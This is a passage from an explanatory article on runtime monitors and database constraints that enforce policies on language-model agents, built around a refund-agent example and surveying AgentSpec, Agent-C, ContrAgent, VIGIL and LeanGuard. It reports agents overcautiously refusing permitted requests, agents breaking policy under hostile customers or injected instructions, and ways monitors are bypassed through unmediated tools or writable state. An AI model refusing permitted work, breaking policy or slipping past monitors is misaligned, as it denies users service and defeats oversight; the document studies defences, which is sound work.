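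- *Currently violated.* The trace so far violates the rule, but some continuation satisfies it.

Each trace has exactly one verdict, which an engineer can work out in advance for each state of the automaton. In the automaton for rule 1, the verdict at Start is "currently satisfied", because the run could end there without breaking the rule but a lookup would break it. The verdict is "permanently satisfied" at Cleared and "permanently violated" at Broken, because no action leads out of either state.

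The automaton for rule 4 has two states, one in which the agent still has to confirm a refund and one in which it doesn't. Each can lead to the other, so a verdict becomes final only when the session ends. Suppose the agent confirms the 10:02 refund at 10:04, issues another at 10:09 and never confirms that one. Rule 4 is currently satisfied until 10:02, currently violated until 10:04, currently satisfied again until 10:09, and currently violated from then on. If the session ends at 10:15, the violation becomes final because no more actions can follow.

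Rules can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied on its own. De Giacomo and colleagues show this with a booking process in which a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. In their example, a customer pays and later cancels without having received a ticket. The first rule is violated for now, and the only way to satisfy it is to issue a ticket, which would break the second. A monitor for the two rules combined reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels, whereas separate monitors report nothing final until the process ends.

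This difference matters if the monitor is supposed to block actions. A combined monitor could block the cancellation. The system of Xiao and colleagues would allow it, because it checks each rule separately at runtime. The system also tests its library of rules for conflicts beforehand, but that test checks whether any run could satisfy all the rules. These rules pass, because the customer could pay, collect the ticket and never cancel.

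A rule can also refer to the verdict on another rule. For example, the shop might require the agent to hand the conversation to a person once it has permanently violated rule 1. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the simplest formula for such a remedy is true even if the handover came before the violation. They also give a stricter formula that counts only a handover after the violation, which is usually what people mean by a remedy.

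### Safety, liveness and monitorability

Rules 1 and 4 behave differently because rule 1 is a safety property and rule 4 is a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined this distinction in the 1980s, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) restates it for finite runs. A property is a safety property if, once a trace violates it, every continuation does too. For example, an agent that has looked up an order too early can't take the lookup back. A property is a liveness property if every trace has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, an agent that owes a confirmation can always send it later.

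Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation within ten actions of each refund. After eleven actions without one, the violation is final, as with a safety property. After eight, the agent can still comply, but the rule would be broken if the session ended then.

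For some properties, no finite trace can prove that a run satisfies or violates them. Suppose the shop replaces separate sessions with one agent that works through a mailbox indefinitely, and rule 4 applies to this unending run. However long the log is, the agent might confirm every refund from then on, including those still outstanding, or it might leave one unconfirmed forever, so the log can't settle whether the run satisfies the rule. Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle it. Rule 4 is not monitorable on an unending run. The property "the agent eventually issues a refund" is monitorable because a single refund settles it, even though no finite log can refute it.

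A monitor can therefore decide rule 4 in customer service only because sessions end. The developer of a continuously running agent has to define an end, for example by treating each customer's request as a separate run, or add a deadline.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that follow a program step by step and can prevent a violation only by stopping the program just before it happens. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

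The reason is that the monitor can't predict what the agent will do next. For example, a trace with an unconfirmed refund breaks a rule, but a later confirmation would repair it. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may stop before confirming it, and the violation becomes final. If the monitor halts the agent before the refund, it also prevents the runs in which the agent would have sent the confirmation. A monitor can avoid this dilemma only if no violation can be repaired, which is the definition of a safety property. If the shop's monitor can only halt the agent, it can guarantee that every refund is confirmed only by blocking all refunds. Schneider's argument also excludes rule 5, because such a monitor checks each run on its own and rule 5 is a property across runs.

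A monitor of this kind also can't enforce every safety property. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation within five minutes of each refund. LTLf can't express this rule, because its operators put events in order without measuring the time between them. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that metric temporal logic adds time bounds. With such a bound, a refund at 10:02 without a confirmation by 10:07 is a final violation, and a monitor can report it at 10:07. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the agent, because the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider makes this point about a limit, in seconds, on how long a system may deny someone a resource. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can stop the program before it reaches the limit.

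*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts how later researchers generalised this point by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For the refund agent, the monitor can only observe the passage of time and anything the customer does. A shop can enforce a rule that the agent make no lookup after the customer withdraws consent, because the monitor controls the lookup, but it can't enforce a rule that customers withdraw consent only before the first lookup.

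### What inserting and delaying actions adds

Ligatti and colleagues asked what a monitor could enforce if it could also change the sequence of actions. Their suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, their insertion automaton can add actions, and their edit automaton can do both. They require that the monitor's output always obey the rule, and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule by replacing every run with a harmless one.

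How much the extra powers help depends on when the monitor must release actions. If it must pass on each action of a compliant run before considering the next, and the program may produce any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. The program might stop while the trace breaks a rule that later actions could repair, so the monitor has to change something at that point. If the program instead continues and repairs the breach itself, the monitor has altered a run that would have complied.

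If the monitor may delay actions, this limit disappears. An edit automaton can hold back every action until the sequence as a whole obeys the rule, and then release them all. Ligatti and colleagues prove that it can enforce any property of finite runs in this way. They illustrate the idea with a market where each customer who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor releases the taking and the payment together, once it has both. (The general proof allows the automaton infinitely many states, so that it can store any number of delayed actions. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can recognise.)

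Delaying works badly for rule 4. The monitor would hold the refund until the agent sent a confirmation, but the agent needs the refund tool's output to know whether the refund succeeded. If the agent announced the refund anyway and the payment company then rejected it, the shop would have followed rule 4 but told the customer something false. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and say that passing actions on one by one is often the right requirement for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program continues.

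Insertion is more promising. The runtime can send a standard email with the amount and payment method whenever the refund tool reports success. The customer may then receive a harmless second confirmation from the agent. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a cable car passenger has to show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. A monitor can add this step at boarding because showing the ticket twice is merely redundant.

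With the automatic email, rule 4 no longer depends on the model. This is probably the best solution for any required action that ordinary code can carry out, but some required actions can't be handled this way. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that need a password or secret key that the monitor doesn't have. For an agent, the more common obstacle is that the action needs a model. For example, ordinary code can't write a helpful explanation of why a refund was smaller than the customer expected.

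### Refusing to end the session

If the agent has to perform the required action itself, the monitor can block other actions but cannot make the agent perform that one. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation as the next action after each refund, written □(refund → ○confirm). The system of Xiao and colleagues handles rules of this form by telling the agent which tool to call next and rejecting every other action. The confirmation may still never happen, because the model may keep proposing the same rejected call or propose nothing. In an older example from Schneider, a monitor can ensure that a seller who has received payment does nothing except provide the service, but the seller can still stop without providing it.

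But the runtime controls when a session closes. If it keeps the session open while a confirmation is outstanding, it replaces rule 4 with the safety property that the session never closes with an unconfirmed refund. The automaton for this property works much like the one for rule 1, with closing the session in place of the lookup. The guarantee has the same form as a Hoare triple. If the session closes, every refund has its confirmation, but the session may never close.

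An agent that never complies would keep running until it ran out of its allotted time or money. A sensible design would therefore limit the number of refusals, then send the standard email or bring in a person. The server may also crash, and a monitor running on it can't prevent that.

Current systems for agents are less strict about the end of a session. When a session ends, the system of Xiao and colleagues sends the agent a reminder for each required action that is still outstanding, and records a violation if the agent doesn't perform it. VIGIL blocks a call at once if it breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step, but judges obligations that wait on a later step when the run ends. In both systems, a rule like "confirm every refund" is something that the monitor measures and encourages, while "no lookup before authentication" is something that it enforces. (How well such systems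 work on real agents is a separate, empirical question.)

### Two assumptions behind every verdict

A verdict is correct only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, which is hard to ensure. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and the predicate for sending has to cover them all. Similarly, the refund agent might have a second tool that lists a customer's recent purchases. If the list includes the same details as an order lookup, the agent can disclose those details without authentication while the automaton for rule 1 stays in Start. Li and colleagues say that VIGIL assumes a complete record of tool calls and can't detect what happens inside an opaque script.

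Missing events can also make the monitor block actions that the rule allows. If a colleague has already verified the customer by phone but the monitor has no record of it, the monitor will block a permitted lookup. The monitor's state also needs protection, because an agent that could write to it could change Start to Cleared.

The other assumption is that the program correctly decides whether each predicate is true. Xiao and colleagues call this step grounding. In one of their examples, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. After the approval is recorded, the agent proposes a $50 refund. Grounding determines that the call is a refund and that its amount exceeds the limit, so the monitor blocks it. The automaton receives only the truth values of the predicates, so a mistake in grounding can make its verdict wrong.

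Such mistakes are easy to make even with simple predicates. If a developer grounds auth as "the agent called the identity tool", a failed identity check will move the automaton to Cleared. If confirm means that a message contains the word "refund", then "your refund has been delayed" counts as a confirmation. Li and colleagues give a less obvious case from software for self-driving cars. An agent estimated how the car's camera was moving, then used the estimate to mark moving objects in a video. One rule required it to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent only ran a format check on the finished result. The monitor had to distinguish that check from the required one.

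Fixed code can ground a predicate incorrectly, but it gives the same answer each time, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it permanently. Rule 6 has a short formula in temporal logic, □¬misleading, and its automaton needs only two states, but no fixed code can ground its one predicate, "misleading".

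## How well do runtime monitors work on language-model agents?

A monitor can in theory enforce rule 1 on any agent, because every lookup passes through the monitor before the tool runs. But somebody has to write the rule in a form that a program can evaluate, connect that program to the agent's loop, and decide what happens after a refusal. Since 2025, several research groups have built monitors for language-model agents and tested them on benchmarks. Three of these monitors, AgentSpec, Agent-C and ContrAgent, take quite different approaches.

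### Rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement

AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a small language in which every rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a planned action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The enforcement is the response. Rule 2 could look like this:

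```
rule @refund_method
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  !is_original_method
  !is_existing_gift_card
enforce
  llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies when the money would go neither to the original payment method nor to an existing gift card. AgentSpec offers four responses:

- *stop* ends the task.
- *user_inspection* asks a person whether to continue.
- *invoke_action* runs an action that the developer chose in advance.
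- *llm_self_examine* informs the model that the planned action breaks the rule and asks for a different one.

Stopping the refund agent would be too drastic, because a customer who asks for a PayPal refund is often entitled to the same amount on her credit card.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used framework for agent programs. AgentSpec can intervene before an action runs, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes the task. Its predicates are ordinary Python functions that take one to three milliseconds to evaluate. The tested agents took 10 to 25 seconds per run on average, so the delay hardly matters.

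AgentSpec's language has no temporal operators, so for rule 1 a developer would have to write a Python function that searches the record of the run for a successful identity check. Kamath and colleagues also point out that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools. That would mean `is_original_method` works only after the agent has looked up the order and the payment method appears in the record of the run.

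Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agents. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online, and planned to run code in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the other 89 cases, the code did not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. AgentSpec flagged 91% of the remaining 364 cases, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". But the researchers, playing the user, also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. For example, one rule flagged all 24 programs that unpacked stored Python objects, and none of them could do any damage.

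The second agent controlled a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories, and with rules it carried out none. One rule prevented 96 dangerous scenarios by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. With the rules, the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. In eight scenarios with a self-driving system, AgentSpec enforced rules from an earlier project, and the car obeyed the traffic laws every time.

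These results show that simple rules can reliably block dangers described in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the coding agent from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are much weaker evidence that such rules would block dangers nobody has anticipated.

### Asking a solver about each call

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, has a specification language for the order of tool calls. Its main forms state that one call must come before another, that one must come after another, or that a condition holds for every call to a tool. Agent-C translates each statement into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". For rule 1, the translation is roughly

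∀t [ lookup(x) at t → ∃t′ < t ( auth at t′ identified the customer who placed x ) ]

In words, for every time t at which the agent looks up an order x, there is an earlier time t′ at which an identity check found the customer who placed that order. When the model begins a tool call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. The model produces the name of a tool and the arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
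2. Agent-C fetches the facts that the specification needs from the stored data, such as whether the payment method matches the order's record.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the specification to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The question is whether any continuation of the run would satisfy the specification.
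4. If the solver finds that one would, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and samples another from the model.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message with the possible reasons.

Agent-C discards a call that would permanently violate a rule, but allows one if later calls can still fix the violation, such as a refund that still needs a confirmation. When the model tries to end the session, the solver checks whether the rules allow the run to end there. If a confirmation is still missing, the session ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally conforms to the specification. The proof assumes that no other process changes the stored data in the meantime, which may be false if several copies of the agent work on the same order.

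Resampling works better when the developer has the model's weights. Agent-C can then go back to the start of the tool call, or to a single bad argument, and make the rejected text less likely on the next attempt. With a commercial model, it has to resend the whole conversation. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in the retail part of tau-bench. Conformance was 100% with both, but resending the conversation raised the average number of discarded tokens per request from 18 to 257 and lowered the task completion rate from 42.1% to 36.5%.

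On commercial models, the results for ordinary customers were as follows. "Completed" counts a task only if the agent also conformed to the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance, without and with Agent-C | Completed, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
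| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall conformance rate of 77.4% and GPT-5 had one of 83.7%. These rates cover 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer tries to obtain something that the policy forbids. In the 17 retail tasks of the second kind, the unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in only four and GPT-5 in about 12, while both models conformed in all 17 with Agent-C. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks, and the same unguarded model would conform less often in a shop where more customers try to cheat.

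Agent-C didn't make the agents less useful on any of these tasks, which is perhaps surprising because it blocks actions. Part of the gain in completed tasks may come from the scoring, which gives an unguarded agent no credit for a correct result it reached by breaking a rule. The gain was larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the retail tasks with Agent-C and 25.5% without it. Agent-C also increased this model's time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

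### Separating the agent's failures from the environment's

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy and rewrites it after each action. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, in which one temporal formula states what the agent may assume about its environment and another states what the agent guarantees in return. The environment includes the tools' outputs, the customer and any other agents.

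For rule 2, the assumption could be that every order record returned by the lookup tool contains a payment method. The guarantee could be that every refund goes to that method or to an existing gift card. At each point in the run, the contract has one of three values:

- *Idle.* The environment has permanently broken the assumption, so the contract requires nothing more of the agent.
- *Failed.* The agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and the assumption may still hold.
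- *Active.* Neither has happened so far.

If the lookup tool returns a record without a payment method, the contract becomes idle, and the developer knows to look for the fault in the tool. If the record is complete and the agent proposes a refund to PayPal, the contract fails because of the agent. Design by contract distinguishes a caller's faults from an operation's in much the same way. ContrAgent can also withhold from the model any tool output that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

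A contract's assumption needs as much care as its guarantee. If a developer assumes that customers always give a correct order number, the contract stops applying after a single typing error, and nothing the agent does afterward will count as a violation when the recorded run is reviewed.

Before the contracts go into use, ContrAgent also checks whether any run could satisfy all their assumptions and guarantees at once. If none could, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that conflict. It doesn't report a group whose assumptions can never all be true together, because those contracts never all apply at the same time. It would report a conflict if one contract required a message to the customer in every session and another prohibited all messages.

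This test misses contracts that conflict only in some runs. Suppose one contract required the agent to ask a manager before every refund and another prohibited it from contacting managers. The agent could never issue a refund, but the test would find no conflict.

### Blocking violations without blocking everything else

A monitor could prevent every violation by blocking every action, so a useful test has to include requests that the policy permits. Xiao and colleagues ran such a test on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures in seven settings, such as a bank, a hotel and a library. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks in which nothing forbidden happened. Each setting had 40 tasks, and all the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

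| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The agent in the first row never received the policy, so its 32% reflects ignorance of the rules more than disobedience. It completed every forbidden task in the hotel setting. With the policy in its prompt, the agent mostly avoided forbidden actions but also refused many requests that the policy allowed. The second model was even more cautious and blocked most of the permitted work.

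The difference grew with the number of rules. The agent that had the policy in its prompt completed 87% of the permitted tasks when there were one or two constraints per task, but only 18% when there were ten or more. With ContrAgent, success never fell below 77% or safety below 92%, however many constraints there were. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety with the policy in the prompt dropped from 94% to 45%, but with ContrAgent it stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak model more capable.

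These numbers have two limitations. First, SOPBench supplies each task's constraints as a structured graph with numeric thresholds, which Xiao and colleagues translated into contracts. A policy that a shop manager wrote in prose would be much harder to translate. Second, the comparison does not include an agent with both the policy in its prompt and a monitor on its calls, which is what a company would probably use. Such an agent might propose fewer forbidden calls, but it might also refuse too many permitted requests, which the monitor could not correct.

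### What VIGIL and LeanGuard prove

VIGIL, the monitor that Li and colleagues built for agents with third-party skills, also uses a solver, but for a narrower question than Agent-C's. It turns the recorded run into a list of facts and checks whether they contradict the policy. If they do, the solver returns the facts and rules that produce the contradiction, and VIGIL uses them to identify the call at fault. The result is a proof about that one run, which could show, for example, that the agent looked up an order at step 2 without a successful identity check before it.

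In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their monitor in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. They defined the exact meaning of the policy language in temporal logic, separately from the code that evaluates it, and proved that the code allows a call exactly when the policy does, for every possible history. This rules out a kind of bug that ordinary testing can miss, such as an "earlier" operator that skips the first event in the log.

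LeanGuard also refuses a call if any data the policy needs is missing. Suppose the policy allows only one refund per order, and the order's record has no field for refunds. A careless program might read the missing field as "no refund so far" and pay, but LeanGuard treats it as an error. LeanGuard also records each call before the tool runs. When the policy allows an operation only once, LeanGuard counts the operation as used until the outcome is known. This matters when the payment company doesn't respond, because the agent can't tell whether the refund went through and a second attempt might pay the customer twice.

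Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on 278 tasks each from tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that broke the formal policy, across 28 conversations. With LeanGuard, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that LeanGuard had blocked the call. When LeanGuard also returned the broken rule and a hint, task success was 70.9%, and the gap from the unguarded agents could be due to chance. The hints made the agents repeat the same bad call less often, but the agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 9.1% of cases, partly because the policy didn't allow some requests in any form.

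Lean can also search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable, and prove that the policy allows the corrected call. LeanGuard had blocked 252 calls because of a wrong argument, and the search found a provable correction for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method, as rule 2 requires. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recorded conversations, so it isn't known whether agents or customers would accept the corrections.

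In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues ran the same models on DTap, a benchmark of malicious instructions, some in the user's request and some in the data that the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's request from 57.9% to 5.9%. But its strict configuration in this test allowed the agents only to read data, and the share of ordinary tasks that they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The exception was telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes to data. The success rate of attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of ordinary work.

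### What "100% conformance" means

Agent-C's 100% means that no completed run violated the policy as Kamath and colleagues wrote it. If their proof is correct and the software has no bugs, no other result was possible. The figure therefore confirms that the software works, but not that the policy itself is right. For example, a refund to a gift card the customer doesn't own would count as conforming, because the "gift_card" condition is loose.

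Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C reduced harm to 0% in the tasks with hostile customers. They count harm only when the agent completes the customer's forbidden goal and breaks the policy, so an agent with 100% conformance has 0% harm by definition. The harm figure therefore adds no evidence. Task completion is more informative, because a guard could ensure perfect conformance and still prevent the agent from completing its tasks.

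A specification can also leave out entire rules. If the shop formalises rules 1 to 4 but omits the other two, an agent could refuse refunds to customers with certain names, mislead everyone else, and still score 100%.

To measure what their formal policy had left out, Sankar and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge each conversation against the benchmark's full written policy. The judge found violations in 9.7% of conversations without a guard and in 6.5% with LeanGuard and its hints, although LeanGuard had approved every call in the second group. The researchers then examined the 88 conversations flagged in that group. Some violated requirements that the formal policy didn't include. In others, the system had wrongly recorded that a customer had agreed to something. The judge also made mistakes, such as objecting to 18 roaming activations that the policy permitted because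 the phone line was abroad. The true rate of violations is therefore unknown, but probably not zero.

### Missing rules and misread events

A monitor can miss a violation because nobody wrote the relevant rule or because it classified an event incorrectly. Xiao and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They ran ContrAgent over 5,435 recorded SOPBench conversations in which agents had done something forbidden, and it detected the violation in 75.1% of them. They then set the most influential predicate, whether the main action had succeeded, to its correct value in every case. Detection rose only to 75.4%, about 16 more conversations, which left roughly 1,340 undetected.

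Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures are due to coverage, meaning that the contracts lacked the necessary rules. The experiment corrected only one predicate, so it doesn't exclude mistakes in the others. But the predicates that matter most in SOPBench are simple ones, such as whether the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded, and a program can read these directly from the log. For a system like this, a developer would gain more by adding missing rules than by improving the way the monitor reads events. (How much of a written policy can become rules of this kind is a separate question.)

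The results on the recorded conversations were also less favourable than those from the live test. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent had achieved 98% safety when it supervised the agent directly, but it detected only 54.7% of the 95 recorded violations by the same model. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The recorded agents may have received the policy and therefore avoided the obvious violations, making mostly unusual ones. False alarms were rare. ContrAgent flagged fewer than 1% of the safe conversations for 19 of the 23 models, and the highest rate was 4.5%.

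Other failures occur in cases that no rule about tool calls could decide. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent to R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agent behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. They describe the records it missed as "semantic rather than procedural", but don't list them. The harm in such records depends on what a text means, not on which tools the agent called or in what order.

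In their test with injected instructions, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent failed to stop required no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through what the agent wrote in its reply. Rule 6 has the same difficulty, because an agent can mislead a customer without calling any tool.

Li and colleagues measured VIGIL against labelled runs too, so their results reflect errors from both missing rules and misread events. On 152 runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. They also examined 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks and confirmed violations in 34. One of these revealed a defect in NVIDIA's specifications, which the maintainer acknowledged.

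### Who ran the tests, and on which models

The people who built these monitors also ran most of the tests. ContrAgent's first two authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source monitor, so they have a commercial interest in the result. One Agent-C author has a position at Meta, and one VIGIL author is at Riema Labs. The AgentSpec and LeanGuard papers list only university affiliations.

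Other teams have run some tests of AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues wrote the tau-bench policies in its language and tested AgentSpec with three Qwen3 models. Average conformance was 82.3% with AgentSpec and 37.8% without a guard. AgentSpec didn't reliably ensure that the agent authenticated the customer first, and it failed to enforce the airline's restrictions on cancellations. In Li and colleagues' comparison, VIGIL detected violations spanning several steps that AgentSpec missed. Both teams were promoting a competing system, and somebody with more experience of AgentSpec might have written better rules. But the results are plausible, because AgentSpec has no built-in way to express the order of actions.

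On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% within the policy under AgentSpec and 35.8% under Agent-C, a smaller gap than the one between their conformance rates. AgentSpec allowed more violations, but Agent-C's stricter checks may have prevented some runs from finishing.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent, the Qwen models in the LeanGuard study, are small. Newer models may commit fewer violations with ordinary customers, leaving less for a monitor to catch. Among the recorded SOPBench conversations, Xiao and colleagues counted 417 with violations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 with violations by GPT-5. The larger Qwen models weren't consistently better at resisting malicious instructions. On DTap without a guard, attacks in the user's request succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest Qwen model, 74.4% against the one with nine billion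 weights, and 40.3% against the largest. A more capable model can also carry out a harmful request more competently, so a developer can't infer from better scores on ordinary tasks that a model needs less supervision.

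## What can database constraints guarantee whatever the agent does?

A runtime monitor protects the shop's records only if every action passes through it. An integrity constraint is enforced by the database itself on every write, whether the write comes from a language model, an old billing program or an employee. But a constraint can refer only to stored data, so of the refund agent's six rules, it best suits rule 2, on where the money goes, and rule 3, on how much the customer gets back.

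### Keys, checks, triggers and assertions

A relational database stores data in tables. The shop might have one table for orders, one for gift cards and one for refunds, with a row for each item and a column for each fact about it, such as the amount. Developers declare constraints in SQL, the standard language for such databases:

- *Key.* No two rows may have the same value in a column or group of columns. For example, each order number belongs to one order.
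- *Foreign key.* A value in one table must also appear in another, so that every refund refers to an existing order.
- *CHECK condition.* A single row must meet a condition, such as amount > 0. Without this one, an agent could record a refund of −$60 and so make room for a real refund that rule 3 forbids.
- *Trigger.* The database runs a small program whenever somebody inserts, changes or deletes a row, and the program can reject the change.
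- *Assertion.* The whole database must meet a condition, which may involve any number of rows and tables.

Foreign keys and a CHECK condition are enough to enforce rule 2. Suppose each refund has one column for a payment method and one for a gift card, and a CHECK condition requires exactly one of them to have a value. One foreign key requires the order number and payment method, taken together, to match a row in the orders table, so the money can go only to the method that paid for that order. Two more require the gift card to belong to the customer and the customer to have placed the order. If the model makes up a gift card, the database rejects the refund because no matching row exists. But it would accept a gift card that the agent had just created, if the agent has a tool for creating them.

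Databases can enforce keys and foreign keys with little computation because they look up the new value in an index instead of reading the whole table. Checking a condition on several rows may take much more. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) explains that most databases therefore limit CHECK conditions to one row, although the SQL standard allows more. The standard has also included assertions since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system that supports them, Oracle 26ai, and its support has significant limitations.

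### Two refunds at once

Rule 3 compares the amount paid for an order with the sum of its refunds, which may be in many rows. As an assertion, it looks like this:

```
CREATE ASSERTION refunds_within_payment CHECK (NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM orders
  WHERE paid < (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM refunds
                WHERE refunds.order_id = orders.order_id)))
```

The assertion requires that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. Since most databases don't support assertions, a developer would probably write a trigger instead. Whenever a program inserts a refund, the trigger adds the new amount to the earlier refunds on that order and signals an error if the total exceeds the payment.

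This trigger works if refunds arrive one at a time. Explaining what happens when they don't requires the idea of a transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. If they all succeed, the program commits the transaction, making its changes permanent. If any fails, the database rolls the transaction back, undoing all its changes. For example, the refund tool might insert a refund and then mark the order as partly refunded in one transaction. If the server crashes between the two writes, the database removes the first one when it restarts.

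Databases also isolate transactions that run at the same time, to a degree the developer can choose. Under serialisable isolation, the strictest level, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order. Many systems use a weaker level by default because it is faster. One common level is snapshot isolation, which *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) describes as giving each transaction a private snapshot of the database from before its first read, and prohibiting two concurrent transactions from modifying the same data.

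Suppose a customer paid $100 for an order and has had no refunds. Two copies of the agent look up the order at about the same time, and each decides to refund $60:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total of committed refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inserts $60; trigger computes 0 + 60 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Inserts $60; trigger computes 0 + 60 | $0 |
| 3 | Commits | | $60 |
| 4 | | Commits | $120 |

Neither trigger detects a violation, because neither agent's snapshot includes the other's refund. Snapshot isolation also allows the second commit because the agents inserted different rows, so the customer gets $120 back on a $100 order.

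This kind of error is called write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives its smallest form, in which one transaction reads x and writes y while another reads y and writes x. The writes don't overlap, but if a constraint connects x and y, the two transactions can break it together. Under serialisable isolation, the two refunds can't both commit, because if they had run one after the other, the second would have found the first $60. The database makes one transaction fail, and if the refund tool retries it, the trigger computes 60 + 60 and rejects the refund.

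The guarantee holds only if every program that issues refunds uses serialisable isolation and handles such failures. Developers have often misunderstood what isolation levels guarantee. For years, PostgreSQL's documentation didn't state that its "serializable" mode fell short of true serialisability.

The shop could also turn rule 3 into a condition on a single row. It adds a column to the orders table for the total refunded, with the CHECK condition refunded ≤ paid, and a trigger adds each new refund to that total. Both agents then have to change the same row. At PostgreSQL's default isolation level, agent B's transaction waits until agent A's commits, then computes 60 + 60 and fails the check. Under snapshot isolation, agent B's transaction fails because agent A's has changed the row. The condition also covers the case where an employee lowers the amount paid after a refund, which the first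 trigger misses. But the trigger has to do the addition. If each agent read a total of 0 and wrote back 60, the column could show $60 after $120 of refunds, so the agent's account should have no permission to change that column.

### Constraints in application code

Long before agents, web developers had moved many such rules from the database into their applications. In *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), Peter Bailis and colleagues studied this practice in Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, and called the application-level checks "feral". According to slides by Burke, they surveyed 67 projects and found that most consistency checks were in the application and that the projects made little use of transactions or locks.

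A typical feral check is meant to prevent two users from registering with the same email address. The application searches for the address and inserts the new user if it finds nothing. If two people submit the same address at once, both searches find nothing and both insertions succeed, as with the two refunds. A key on the email column would prevent this. Bailis and colleagues found that up to 86.9% of the uses of feral checks protected the data, while the rest could let concurrent users corrupt it.

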